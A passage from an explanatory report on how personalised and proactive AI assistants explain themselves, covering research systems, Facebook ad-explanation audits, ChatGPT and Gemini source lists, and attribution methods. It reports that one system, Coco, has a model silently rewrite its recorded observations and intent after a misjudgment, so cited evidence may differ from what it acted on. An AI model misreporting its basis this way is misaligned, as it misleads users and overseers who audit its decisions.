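Some propositions had poor support. One participant reported a proposition based on a phishing email, which the system took as a sign of the participant's interests. Others found that the system gave too much weight to a single hobby or a recent purchase, which is the mistake in the concert example. The system also occasionally invented applications that weren't on the user's computer.

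The accuracy figures don't measure how common this was, because participants judged only whether a proposition was true. A true proposition can still rest on bad evidence. For example, the woman might love heavy metal but have bought those tickets only for her brother.

Participants quickly explained factual propositions, such as their research topics, by pointing to websites, files or messages. These explanations were the participants' own reconstructions, so they show that the propositions were plausible but not where the system got them. They found it harder to work out why the system had written judgments such as "P4 is unhappy with their job."

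A counterfactual test would remove the receipt, rerun the step that writes propositions and check whether "enjoys heavy metal" still appears. Shaikh and colleagues switched off whole components of the system to see how accuracy changed, but do not report removing single observations.

### Did the sentence drive the suggestion?

The paper has one informative demonstration of this link. The first author, while hurrying to finish the paper, asked a language model whether now was a good time for a film. Without the user model, the language model answered yes and recommended films that didn't interest the author. With the user model, its answer took into account that the deadline was a few hours away and that many comments on the draft were unresolved. When the researchers then removed everything related to the deadline from the user model, the language model again answered yes, and recommended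 suitable films.

So the contents of the user model can change an answer. But this was a single example in which the user had asked a question, and the researchers removed a whole topic at once. It doesn't show that any particular sentence in the model led Gumbo to make any particular suggestion.

It is hard to tell whether Gumbo's suggestions depend on its written propositions, because its prompt also contains the raw observations. A suggestion could be based directly on the receipt rather than on the proposition "enjoys heavy metal". One participant praised a moving plan that accounted for a roommate, a budget and the move-in date, but those details could have come from either the propositions or the observations.

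Simply deleting the sentence would not settle the matter. Gumbo adds the observations attached to each proposition it retrieves, so deleting "enjoys heavy metal" may take the receipt out of the prompt too. A proper test has to change the two separately:

| Change before the rerun | If the concert suggestion remains | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence and the receipt | Something else was enough to produce it | At least one of them mattered |
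| Delete only the sentence | The model could do without the sentence | The model needed the sentence |
| Delete only the receipt | The model could do without the receipt | The model needed the receipt |
| Keep the receipt, but change the sentence to "bought metal tickets for her brother" | Her correction did not stop the suggestion | Her correction worked |

The tester would have to repeat each run several times, since a language model's suggestions vary even when its input stays the same. The tester would also have to keep the step that writes propositions switched off, or the system might read the receipt and restore the deleted sentence. The stored rationale could also affect the result, because if it still describes the tickets as a sign of the user's taste, the model will read that alongside the corrected sentence.

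The last row of the table matters most to the user because she wants to know whether the assistant will stop suggesting metal concerts once she has corrected it. Shaikh and colleagues asked participants whether they had edited any propositions but did not report how edits affected later suggestions.

Even when a sentence does influence a suggestion, it doesn't determine what the suggestion will be. In Lumière, a number in a table had an exact effect on the result, whereas "Enjoys heavy metal" could lead a language model to suggest a concert, a T-shirt or nothing, depending on the rest of the prompt. The user therefore can't predict what the system will do just by reading its guesses about her.

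### IntPro keeps the link between action and goal

A list of propositions can leave out how the system inferred a user's goal from her action. Participants in the study for *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* wanted this explanation more than details of what the assistant had sensed.

*IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers what a user wants from something she does, such as highlighting a term in an article, and writes an "intent explanation" that states the action, the goal behind it and the cue that connects them. For the concert tickets, the explanation might read: "She bought tickets to a metal concert because she wants to hear metal live; people usually attend the concerts they buy tickets for." The user can then see the weak assumption and dispute it.

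IntPro uses these explanations to search the user's history for similar cases. A language model writes the explanations for past cases after being given the correct intent, so they resemble post-hoc rationalisations. For a new case, IntPro decides whether it needs to search. If so, it writes one or more candidate explanations without being given the correct intent and uses them as search queries.

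Liu and colleagues compared search queries, using the same model for the final inference each time. On posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, the model identified 47 per cent of intents correctly without search, 60 per cent when the query was the post itself, and 64 per cent when it was an intent explanation. On highlighted passages, explanations improved on the best alternative query by less than half a percentage point.

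This is a kind of causal test because it shows that the wording of the query affects the results. But it measures average accuracy, not whether the explanation IntPro gives with its final answer identifies what produced that answer. Training rewarded the system for finding the correct intent, using the required format and choosing well whether to search. It did not reward faithful explanations, so a convincing but false explanation would not lower the reward as long as the intent was right.

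### Coco condenses its rules into insights

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the GUM method for a desktop assistant called Coco, which must cite the ID numbers of the observations that support each of its propositions. Before Coco decides whether to step in, it writes down what it sees, what the user probably wants and a brief rationale. It also learns when to help by deriving rules from whether the user accepts or dismisses its offers. After several days with one of the researchers, for example, it had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but to stay silent when they were scrolling through the document.

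A further step condenses these rules into broader insights about the user, each citing some of the rules as examples. The examples make an insight easier to check, and the user can keep, edit or reject it. However, it is unclear from the paper whether Coco then works from the insights or still from the detailed rules. If it uses the rules, the user is reading only a summary of what it works from.

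Coco's evidence can also change after it makes a decision. When the user's reaction shows that Coco misjudged a moment, a language model rewrites Coco's description of the screen and of the user's intent to fit the right decision. The model is instructed to stay within the record and not to mention the correction. The new version may go into long-term memory. If the user later follows a citation back to the evidence, she could find this rewritten description instead of the one Coco acted on. An assistant that offers such citations as explanations should keep the original description.

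In a week-long study with ten participants, Coco's F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 combines the share of the assistant's offers that users wanted with the share of users' needs that it detected. The researchers disabled editing, so the study did not measure the effect of users' corrections.

Shao and colleagues did test the effect of the written text on a benchmark with simulated users. When Coco had to answer only yes or no, without first writing its observation, intent and rationale, F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.30 for one model but rose slightly for another model trained with a different method. The writing therefore often helps Coco decide, but this does not show that any particular rationale gives the real reason for a decision. Several participants wanted to see more of what Coco had learned. The researchers leave brief explanations of its suggestions to future work, even though Coco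 already writes a rationale for every decision.

### Satori separates beliefs, desires and intentions

*Satori* (Li, Turakhia and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay guidance on what the wearer sees. Satori divides its user model into belief, desire and intention. Belief covers whether the wearer knows how to do the task and where to find the objects for it. Desire is the wearer's goal, and intention is their immediate next step.

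For the concert, the belief might be that she hasn't heard about Saturday's show, the desire might be to hear live metal, and the intention might be to look for a ticket. These fields would make it easier for her to say which part of the guess was wrong.

Sixteen people used Satori for everyday tasks and compared it with guidance that professional designers had prepared. Satori performed about as well in timing, comprehensibility and usefulness, but such a comparison can't show whether the contents of the three fields produced that result. Dividing a guess into fields makes it clearer, but a language model could fill in every field plausibly without acting on any of them.

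### What a sentence leaves out

Summing up behaviour in a sentence always loses some detail. "Regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" leaves out the evidence, which was a video during writing and some messages during a meeting. It also turns a few events into a habit, and the confidence rises from 6 to 10. Likewise, "enjoys heavy metal" omits that the user bought tickets only once, in March, and may have bought them for somebody else.

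The conditions under which a statement holds are especially easy to leave out. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (2026) points out that lessons in natural language usually leave these conditions implicit, which makes similar situations hard to tell apart. "Likes suggestions for the weekend" might be true when the user is bored on a Thursday evening but not when she is working to a deadline. Adding every condition would make the sentence more accurate, but also longer and less likely to be read.

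If the system keeps the original observations, the link to them can restore some of this detail, but the user still sees only what the program recorded. Participants in the Gumbo study noted that it missed whatever they did on their phones or away from the computer. If the woman agreed on the birthday present with her family over dinner, the user model will not show that the tickets were a gift.

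### What users can repair by editing

Editing works best for facts about the user. If she changes "enjoys heavy metal" to "bought metal tickets for her brother", the system can weigh her correction against the receipt the next time it sees the receipt. This is probably safer than deleting the sentence, which would leave nothing to contradict the receipt. But GUMs constantly revise their propositions, so unless the system protects sentences the user wrote, it could merge her correction into a new guess.

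She has less control over when the assistant interrupts. Correcting what the model wrote about her taste in music won't directly change its ratings of the costs and benefits of interrupting, because those ratings are not propositions about her. She could add the proposition "doesn't want suggestions at short notice", which the model could read when it rates the next interruption, but it might still rate that interruption as worthwhile.

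Some users don't want to see certain propositions about themselves, even accurate ones. One participant in the email study said a proposition wasn't wrong, but that it felt "kind of weird seeing this in writing". A participant in the Gumbo study would have hidden propositions about ability even if they were true. Shaikh and colleagues ask whether an assistant should show users its propositions as they are, show a sanitised version or hide them altogether. Sanitising them would spare people's feelings, but the page would no longer work as an explanation, because users wouldn't be reading the propositions the system uses. If a user deletes an accurate but unflattering proposition herself, the page still matches the propositions the system uses, though the system's suggestions may get worse.

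## Facebook's explanations of why a user sees an ad

Facebook's ads have a "Why am I seeing this?" button that opens a short explanation in plain language. An ad resembles an action a proactive assistant takes on its own, because the user didn't ask for it and much of the targeting rests on guesses about her. A user who reads a stored sentence about herself can seldom check whether it led to a particular suggestion. Outsiders could check Facebook's explanations because anyone can buy an ad on the site, and the buyer knows which users she asked for.

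In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) compared Facebook's explanations with the truth. They divided the path from a user's data to an ad into three processes. First, Facebook infers attributes of the user, such as an interest in photography. An advertiser then selects an audience by choosing attributes or uploading a list of email addresses or phone numbers. Finally, an auction among advertisers determines which ad the user sees. The audit covered explanations of the first two processes but not the auction, whose result depends on every rival bid.

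### How the audit worked

The team wrote a Chrome extension that recorded the ads a volunteer saw on Facebook, along with the explanations behind the button. The researchers asked around among colleagues and relatives, and 35 people installed it. It collected 26,173 different ads. The researchers could not tell from this data what Facebook had left out of its explanations, because only the advertisers knew whom they had targeted.

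So the researchers ran their own ads. They looked up the attributes Facebook had assigned to the volunteers and used combinations of these to target ads for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. Each ad had its own wording, so the team could match it to its explanation. To make sure the volunteers would see the ads, the team bid 25 euros per thousand showings, although Facebook suggested 7 or 8. It also narrowed the audience, sometimes to an uploaded list of people that included the volunteers. Because campaigns with an audience of fewer than 20 often failed, the team added strangers from public records to the list.

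Of 135 ad campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. From these campaigns, the team collected 254 explanations from 14 people, and it knew which targeting criteria it had entered for the ad behind each explanation.

### What Facebook told the recipients

Most explanations had two parts. The first stated a reason as fact, beginning with words like "One reason you're seeing this ad is". The second began "There may be other reasons" and listed an age range, a gender and a place.

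In 79 campaigns, the team targeted two or three attributes at once, and every recipient had all of them. Facebook never named more than one in the first part. Which one it named followed a pattern:

| What the researchers targeted | What Facebook named |
|---|---|
| Two attributes of the same type, such as video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) | The more common one, here video games |
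| A demographic attribute and an interest | The demographic attribute |
| An interest and an uploaded contact list | The interest |
| An uploaded contact list and a behaviour | The contact list |
| An attribute bought from the data broker Acxiom | Acxiom, but not the attribute |
| A contact list, minus people with a certain attribute | The contact list |

The preference for the more common attribute held in all 52 explanations from 23 campaigns. Andreou and colleagues say their results suggest this rule but don't prove it. The order of the types is even less certain, because some combinations appeared in only one or three campaigns. The small number of volunteers matters less for the finding that explanations were incomplete, since a single example is enough to show that.

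The researchers found that the second part could be misleading. In 65 campaigns, they specified no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in or near the recipient's location. In the slides for their talk, Andreou and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who targets people interested in koalas and kangaroos. They consider it incorrect to tell a recipient that the advertiser wants to reach people interested in wallabies, and misleading to say that it *may* want to reach them. They do not believe that Facebook misled people on purpose, and think it added the recipient's location automatically when the advertiser had given none.

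### A true sentence that hides the reason

*Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* (Goga, 2019) describes an ad that Goga's team targeted at specific people by email address, adding the interests "Photography" and "Facebook". Facebook told recipients only that they were interested in Facebook, as were 1.3 billion other people. Goga also found that when an advertiser typed "alcoholic" into the targeting tool, the suggestions included people interested in Alcoholics Anonymous.

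Suppose that a lender, Northgate Loans, had selected that interest and added "Facebook". Suppose also that 2 million people had the interest in Alcoholics Anonymous, and that 1.3 million of them had both. Under the rule the audit found, a woman who received the ad would have read:

> "One reason you're seeing this ad is that Northgate Loans wants to reach people interested in Facebook."

Facebook's explanation is true. Removing the recorded interest in Facebook from her data would have taken her out of the audience, but so would removing the interest in Alcoholics Anonymous, so this test can't distinguish the two. Changing the lender's criteria can distinguish them. Dropping "Facebook" increases the audience from 1.3 million to 2 million, while dropping "Alcoholics Anonymous" increases it to 1.3 billion. Facebook has left out the attribute that explains why she sees the ad when almost everyone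 else on the site does not.

In Miller's Challenger example, Facebook's rule would attribute the explosion to the oxygen rather than the faulty seals. The rest of the explanation makes this worse because it lists the woman's age and where she lives as the other possible reasons, so she will probably conclude that the lender knows nothing personal about her.

An advertiser could deliberately exploit the rule to keep a sensitive attribute out of the explanation by adding another attribute that nearly everybody has. This would exclude almost none of its audience. A broad demographic attribute would probably work too, since it takes precedence over any interest.

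In Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete*, Facebook replied that it reviewed every ad to catch malicious advertisers before their ads ran. It also said that users disliked "creepiness", such as explanations that cite their exact purchases, although the same users wanted specific explanations.

The concern about creepiness has some merit, since the woman may not want the words "Alcoholics Anonymous" on her screen when somebody is sitting next to her. Andreou and colleagues accept that a short, incomplete explanation can be better than a full list. They propose choosing which attributes to include by how rare or how sensitive they are, though sensitivity varies from person to person. A regulator checking for discrimination might need the whole list. Facebook's rule met neither need, because it kept only the most common attribute.

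### Two questions about one attribute

Even if Facebook had named the right attribute, the woman could still ask why the lender chose it and why Facebook assigned it to her.

Only the advertiser can say why it chose a particular audience. A lender might target users interested in Alcoholics Anonymous because it expects people in recovery to be short of money, while a clinic might target them to offer help. Facebook's explanation would have the same wording in both cases.

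Only Facebook can answer the second question, and it had a separate page for this, the Ad Preferences Page, which listed the attributes it had inferred about each user. The volunteers' pages listed between 4 and 893 attributes, with a median of 153, and on average about 4 per cent of them changed every day. Facebook gave reasons only for interests, and 97 per cent of those reasons did not identify the action behind the inference. If the woman who bought the concert tickets had clicked on an ad while looking for her brother's present, her page would show that she had clicked on an ad related to heavy metal, but not which ad or when. She might remember that ad, but if her page listed 153 attributes, she would be unlikely to remember what she did to prompt the others.

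Data brokers supplied 45 per cent of the ready-made attributes that Facebook offered advertisers in the United States, including estimates of net worth. None of the brokers' attributes appeared on any volunteer's page. A Facebook representative said that the company left them out deliberately because it had not collected the data itself. Because the ad explanations named only the broker, a user could not learn from either the page or the explanation that an advertiser had targeted her based on her estimated net worth.

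Users could remove an interest from the list but could not correct one or add another, according to The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It* (2021). The woman could have deleted "heavy metal" but, unlike in Gumbo, could not have recorded that the tickets were a present.

### What Meta changed

Facebook revised the explanations in July 2019. Thulasi (2019), in *Understand Why You’re Seeing Certain Ads and How You Can Adjust*, announced that users would see more of the reasons for an ad, including the interests or categories that had matched them with it and the source of that information, such as a page they had liked. The Ad Preferences Page would also list businesses that had uploaded the user's contact details. These changes address the main faults the audit found. Thulasi describes the old version as highlighting one or two of the "most relevant" reasons, which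 is hard to reconcile with a rule that picked the most common attribute.

Meta made a larger revision in February 2023. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023) explained that the tool would now summarise by topic how the user's activity on and off Meta's services "may inform" the machine learning models that select ads. Meta extended this version to the Instagram feed later that year, to Stories in 2024 and to Reels in April 2025.

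The new version covers part of what the first audit set aside, the platform's own choice of recipients. Three Meta employees described the difficulties in a talk, *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, 2023). The models make "nonintuitive connections" between activity and ads, the system chains several models together, and the explanation has to be ready in one or two seconds. "May inform" is therefore probably honest wording. But it also has the problem that the koala example illustrates, since a user who reads that her activity on sports pages may have played a part can't tell whether it did.

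### Audits after advertisers handed over the targeting

By the time Meta made these changes, advertisers were choosing fewer attributes themselves. For *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses*, Chouaki, Bouzenia and colleagues (2022) collected 102,000 ads from 890 US users between November 2020 and January 2021. Only about a third of the businesses had targeted any of their ads by anything more specific than age, gender, location and language. In the group's earlier study, 64 per cent of ads had used more specific criteria. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts businesses and the second counts ads, but the difference is large. Chouaki and colleagues conclude that advertisers now prefer to leave the targeting to Facebook.

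An explanation that covers only the advertiser's choices loses most of its value when this happens. "The advertiser wants to reach people over 18 in the United States" can fully describe what the advertiser entered without explaining why a user saw the ad.

For *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 Facebook ads and their explanations from 201 participants in early 2024. Some ads were for things available only in one area, such as houses for sale or local events. For 67 per cent of these, the explanation gave only generic criteria such as a minimum age and residence in the United States.

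Someone selling a house in one town hardly needs to reach the whole country, so these explanations must omit something. It could be a location the advertiser entered or a selection Meta's software made for the advertiser. Castleman and Korolova suspect Advantage+, a Meta tool that finds an audience without detailed criteria from the advertiser, but they concede that they cannot reliably tell, because they collected other people's ads and did not know the true targeting.

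Castleman and Korolova also tested whether users could act on the explanations. A randomly chosen group marked "See less" for ads about either parenting or body weight control. The share of such ads did not fall significantly compared with a control group, and Castleman and Korolova call the setting ineffective. Their data are too limited to support that conclusion, because only 46 people used the setting for parenting and 28 for body weight, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. For parenting, the share fell from 16 to 14 per cent among people who used the setting and rose from 13 to 19 per cent among those who did not. The explanations were little help to anyone who still saw such ads a week later, because most gave only generic criteria.

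### Planting the cause

The researchers in the 2018 audit could identify what an explanation left out because they had created the cause themselves, both with the ads and, on a smaller scale, with a user's data. To control the data, they opened a fake account and used it only to like 7 pages about US politics and 15 about television shows. Facebook inferred 27 interests from these likes and explained each by saying that the user had liked a related page. The team found no sign of error, but an explanation could only have been wrong if it cited some other activity, since the account had done nothing except like pages.

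A stricter test compares accounts that differ in only one item. Andreou and colleagues describe earlier tools, including XRay and Sunlight, that ran controlled experiments to estimate which of a user's actions, such as receiving a certain email, had triggered an ad.

An outside auditor could test the concert assistant in the same way, with two accounts that differ only in whether the mailbox contains the receipt. To test for misleading selection, the auditor could set up an account where a suggestion depends on both a sensitive item and a harmless one, such as a letter from a clinic and a free evening, and see which one the assistant mentions.

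Planting data does not reveal every reason a user sees an ad. Andreou and colleagues knew their own targeting criteria, but not why the auction had picked these 14 people from the audience. Facebook's terms also allowed it to show an ad to people outside the advertiser's criteria, so receiving one did not prove that a user had the targeted attribute. When the team looked for attributes missing from the Ad Preferences Page, it therefore counted a case only if Facebook's own explanation confirmed the targeting. Test accounts are also much simpler than real ones, so an explanation that is accurate for an account with 22 likes may not be for one that somebody has used for ten years.

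## Source lists and activity logs in ChatGPT and Gemini

Auditors can plant data in test accounts, but an ordinary user has only what the company shows her in her own account. In ChatGPT and Gemini, this is mostly a source list, which shows the stored items, such as chats or emails, that the company presents as the basis for a response. OpenAI's newest assistant also has an activity log.

### The Sources panel in ChatGPT

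In May 2026 OpenAI began showing "Sources" under some of ChatGPT's personalised answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the panel can list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails that helped personalise the answer. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon and ChatGPT recommends only places with soundproofed rooms. In the panel she finds a chat in which she asked how to help her father with his insomnia, a connection she would hardly have guessed from the hotels alone. She can delete that chat or mark it as not relevant.

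OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor that shaped a response, and its help page describes some that might be missing. ChatGPT can add a remembered detail, such as the user's location, to a web search, which changes what the model reads before it responds. OpenAI may also use some personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned memory off.

A separate memory summary gives an overview of what ChatGPT may use in any conversation. The user can highlight a passage and correct it, much as a Gumbo user could edit a proposition. But OpenAI leaves out of the summary details it considers less relevant or unsuitable, and some from sources it doesn't display individually. So a user who finds nothing there about her health can't conclude that ChatGPT remembers nothing about it.

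The summary also offers the option "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this reduces future references to the information and leaves the original chat or email in place. It describes the option as a change to personalisation, so the option may do more than reduce mentions. If ChatGPT stopped mentioning a fact but kept using it, the user would be worse off, because she would lose her only sign that the fact was affecting the answers.

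It is also unclear whether the Sources list comes from software that records the model's input or from the model itself, because OpenAI does not specify this on its help page. Software can reliably record which items the model received, but a model asked to name its sources may choose the ones that fit its answer. VentureBeat, a technology news site, calls the list "model-reported context" and warns companies that it may conflict with their own logs of what a system retrieved.

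### References in Gemini's answers

Google launched Personal Intelligence, the Gemini feature behind the concert-ticket error, in the United States in January 2026. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, promised that Gemini "will try to reference or explain the information it used" so that users can verify it. If it doesn't, users can ask, but the model's own account of its answer may not be accurate.

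Woodward, a Google vice president, was queuing at a tyre shop when he asked Gemini for his minivan's tyre size. Gemini also suggested one set of tyres for daily driving and another for all weathers, and mentioned the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in his photos. The answer included this reason, so he could read it without opening anything else. The reason is plausible, but the trips may not have affected the suggestion, since Gemini might well suggest all-weather tyres to any minivan owner.

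Google's paper on the feature describes this kind of help as "proactively" finding the right tyres. Woodward had started the conversation with a question, though, and Gemini was adding to its answer. He writes that Gemini accesses the connected data to answer specific requests and to do things for the user. By that description, the assistant launched in January was personalised but only slightly proactive.

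Google has released other features that come closer. Magic Cue, which arrived with the Pixel 10 phones in August 2025, can show a flight booking when the user calls the airline. Google also has an agent called Gemini Spark, which the software developer Willison describes on his blog as a hosted product for ordinary users. However, an agent that can carry out long tasks does not necessarily start them without being asked.

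Personal Intelligence has since expanded well beyond the United States, though Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria as exceptions. The page also repeats the promise to reference or explain.

### Pulse and dots

OpenAI's own proactive products give a different kind of explanation. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented a feature that does research overnight, using the user's chats, memory and feedback, and shows the results as cards the next morning. Users could also connect Gmail and their calendar.

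One card in the announcement advised a student to time his travel plans to the release of train tickets. It began with a reason: "You've been optimizing school holidays into long weekends". The student believed the card came from a conversation the day before about arranging his time off during a grant period in Taiwan. The card fits that conversation, but the model wrote the reason and the advice together, so the topic may have come from something else.

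Pulse cards come every morning, which explains why a user sees one now but not why its topic was selected. The last screen in OpenAI's example partly addresses this in advance by listing the topics planned for the next day, including parenting tips and science fiction novels, with a prompt for other requests. A user with no children could object before the parenting tips arrive. She could also compare the list with the next day's cards, so it is one of the few statements in these products that she can check for herself. The cards, along with the reasons written on them, disappear after a day unless she saves them or asks a follow-up question.

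OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents. Each has its own computer in the cloud, works in the apps that the user connects, and can act between conversations. On 2 December, OpenAI extended access to all Plus subscribers and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced this wider release, gives an example in which a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot looks up the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. An activity view shows what a dot is working on across ChatGPT, Slack and text messages, and what it is monitoring in the background.

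None of these displays covers all five steps between the user's data and a message:

| Display | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Sources | Some of the data, and any saved memories it lists | The inferred intent, the decision to personalise and the wording |
| ChatGPT's memory summary | An overview of the user model | Which parts of it affected a given answer |
| Gemini's references | Some of the data and sometimes, in the text of the answer, how it bears on the request | What else Gemini retrieved, and how much each item mattered |
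| Pulse cards | A short description of what the user has been doing; the time is fixed | Where the description came from, and why this topic won |
| Dots' activity view | Actions, and the things a dot is watching for | The evidence for a guess, and why the dot acted instead of waiting |

The list of what a dot is watching comes closest to showing an inferred intent. If the list still includes apartments after the user has signed a lease, she can see, before the dot sends her anything, that it has misjudged what she wants.

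### Google's known errors, and which ones a source list exposes

Google has published Venkatachary's description of eight kinds of error in Personal Intelligence. These are useful cases for judging source lists, because we can ask whether a list of the items used would help the user notice each error.

| Known error | Google's example | Would a source list help? |
|---|---|---|
| Relying too heavily on one interest | A trip to Australia planned around coffee shops | A little, since it would name the interest but not how much it counted |
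| Taking another person's tastes for the user's | Concert tickets bought as a present | Yes, if it names the receipt |
| Incomplete information | A summary of last month that covers only a fraction of it | No, since the missing items are missing from the list too |
| Mixing up dates | An application deadline treated as past when it is still to come | Yes, if she opens the email |
| Misreading relationships | A sibling labelled as a friend | It would show which email caused the confusion |
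| Missing a major life change | Dinner reservations for an anniversary with a former partner | She can see the error without it, but it may show which record to remove |
| Treating a purchase as final | The sequel to a book that the user returned | Yes, because she will remember returning the book |
| Overlooking a correction | A steakhouse, a week after she said she doesn't usually eat steak | Hardly |

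A source list helps most when the system misread an item it retrieved. The user recognises the receipt or order confirmation and has information about it that the system lacks. The list helps much less when the error comes from an item the system failed to find, such as the message confirming that she returned the book, because she has to remember that the message exists and notice that it isn't listed.

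A source list may not show that the assistant overlooked a correction such as "I don't usually eat steak". If the system never retrieved the correction, the list will not contain it, and few users would look for it there. If the system retrieved it but the model ignored it, the list may include it as a source of the suggestion it should have prevented.

A source list is more useful when it is specific. Woodward gives the example of a father whose photos show him on a golf course hundreds of times because his son plays. An assistant could wrongly infer that the father loves golf. Listing "Google Photos" as the source would tell him very little. Seeing a few of the pictures would make the mistake obvious to him, and reading the sentence "you love golf" would do so faster. Likewise, in a household that shares a YouTube account, "your YouTube history" may refer mostly to what the children watched.

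Over-personalisation can also be so subtle that the user doesn't look for a cause. Google's paper mentions a model that assumes someone wants running socks because she has a marathon coming up, and another that keeps mentioning that the user is a software engineer. A user can notice an itinerary full of coffee shops without a source list, but she may believe the recommended socks are just the best ones. In that case, a list that includes her race registration would give her new information.

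In Google's example of the confused dates, the model tells the user that her application deadline has passed. The same error could be worse in a proactive assistant, which acts without being asked. It might draw the same conclusion and send no reminder, leaving her without a message to question or a source list to open.

### Why "retrieved" does not mean "caused"

An email affects a suggestion only if the system finds it and gives it to the model, and the model then writes something different because of it. Software can record exactly which emails it found and passed on, but that record can't show whether any of them changed the suggestion. The model may receive forty emails and still produce a suggestion it would have made to anybody.

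Deleting a saved memory from the model's input can also fail to reveal the memory's influence. For example, a memory may lead the system to search for running shops, the search returns an advertisement for shoes, and the model bases its suggestion on the advertisement. Deleting the memory but keeping the search results doesn't change the suggestion, even though the system would never have run the search without the memory. A fair test has to remove the memory before the search and rerun everything that follows.

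The model may not read the item named in the source list. Google says Personal Intelligence can "synthesize" the items it finds as well as select them. According to the same paper, Google trains on "summaries, excerpts and inferences used to help answer your prompts". So the system appears to record, in some form, inferences from a user's mailbox and use them to answer. Users most need to read these inferences, but Google's promise covers only the information from the connected sources.

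Users of both products can run a crude test of whether personal information affected an answer by asking again without it. Woodward points out that a Gemini user can regenerate a response without personalisation. A ChatGPT user can ask the same question in a temporary chat after choosing "Unpersonalized". If Woodward had tried this with the tyres and Gemini had still suggested the all-weather set, his road trips would not have been needed to produce that suggestion.

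This removes all personal data at once, so it can show that something about her affected the answer but not which item did. A single rerun may also differ by chance. If coffee shops fill the Australian itinerary in four of five personalised answers and none of five unpersonalised ones, she has fairly good evidence that her data caused this.

Testing one item in ChatGPT is harder, because she may have to delete it, and deletions take time to reach every part of the system. An answer she requests a minute later might still draw on the deleted memory. The test also works only for questions she can ask again, so she can't use it on messages a dot sends unasked.

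### Two sources that are each enough

Even a company that can rerun everything will miss backup causes if it removes only one item at a time. Suppose a user told ChatGPT in March that she was training for a marathon, and ChatGPT saved this as a memory. In June she hurt her knee and gave up running. She still gets a suggestion for a long route every Friday, and its sources are the saved memory and the March chat.

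ChatGPT's design makes such pairs likely. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. On its help page, OpenAI tells users who want to remove remembered information to delete both and to check the memory summary, files and connected apps.

Suppose further that either source is enough to produce the suggestion. A tester would find this:

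| What the model has | Suggestion? |
|---|---|
| Memory and chat | Yes |
| Memory only | Yes |
| Chat only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

When both the memory and the chat are present, removing either one alone doesn't change the suggestion. Each source therefore scores zero, and a tester who stopped there would report that the suggestion had nothing to do with the marathon.

The Shapley value avoids this result. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. The partners join one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average of what it adds on joining. For *n* sources, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the model makes the suggestion when it has only the sources in the set *S*, and 0 if it doesn't. The share of source *i* is

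φ(*i*) = (1 / *n*!) · Σ [ *v*(sources before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(sources before *i*) ],

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders.

The memory and the chat can come in two orders. In each order, the first source adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each source gets (1 + 0) / 2, or one half.

This is a better description than two zeros, but it can still mislead the user about what to do. Each source also gets one half when the assistant suggests a route only if it has the marathon memory and sees a free Saturday in the calendar, because whichever comes second adds 1.

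| | Either source is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one source | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each source | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What she must remove to stop the suggestion | Both | Either one |

A panel that showed "memory 50%, chat 50%" would look the same whether the suggestion needed both sources or either one was enough. If she deleted only the memory, the suggestion would stop in the first case but not in the second. From the slightly longer explanation "Either of these would have been enough", she would know that she had to delete both to stop the suggestion.

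### Context attribution by repeated removal

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires running the model with every combination of sources. Two sources have 4 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 40 have about a trillion. Researchers in a field called context attribution have therefore looked for methods that need fewer runs.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published *ContextCite*, one of the best-known methods, in 2024. It splits the model's input into sources, typically sentences, and randomly leaves some out, with each source having a 50% chance of being dropped. It does this dozens of times, each time calculating how probable the original answer would have been with only the remaining sources. This takes less computation than having the model write a new answer each time, and it avoids the problem that two answers may differ by chance.

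The method then fits a simple formula to the results:

predicted score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

The score is the log-odds of the original answer, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much that source supported the answer. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few sources.

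Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the weights by removing the highest-weighted sources to see how far the probability of the answer fell, and by testing whether the formula could predict the effect of removals it had not been fitted to. As few as 32 runs gave useful results. They tested the method on tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from documents, where the relevant sentence is often easy to point to. A guess about what someone wants, based on a year of mail, may instead depend on many weak signals.

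In the marathon example, a formula of this kind handles two redundant sources well. For simplicity, suppose the score is 1 if the suggestion appears and 0 if it doesn't. Fitting the formula to all four combinations gives each source a weight of one half, the same as its Shapley value. The fit isn't perfect, because the formula adds the effects of sources that can substitute for each other. It predicts a score of 1.25 when both are present, though the maximum is 1.

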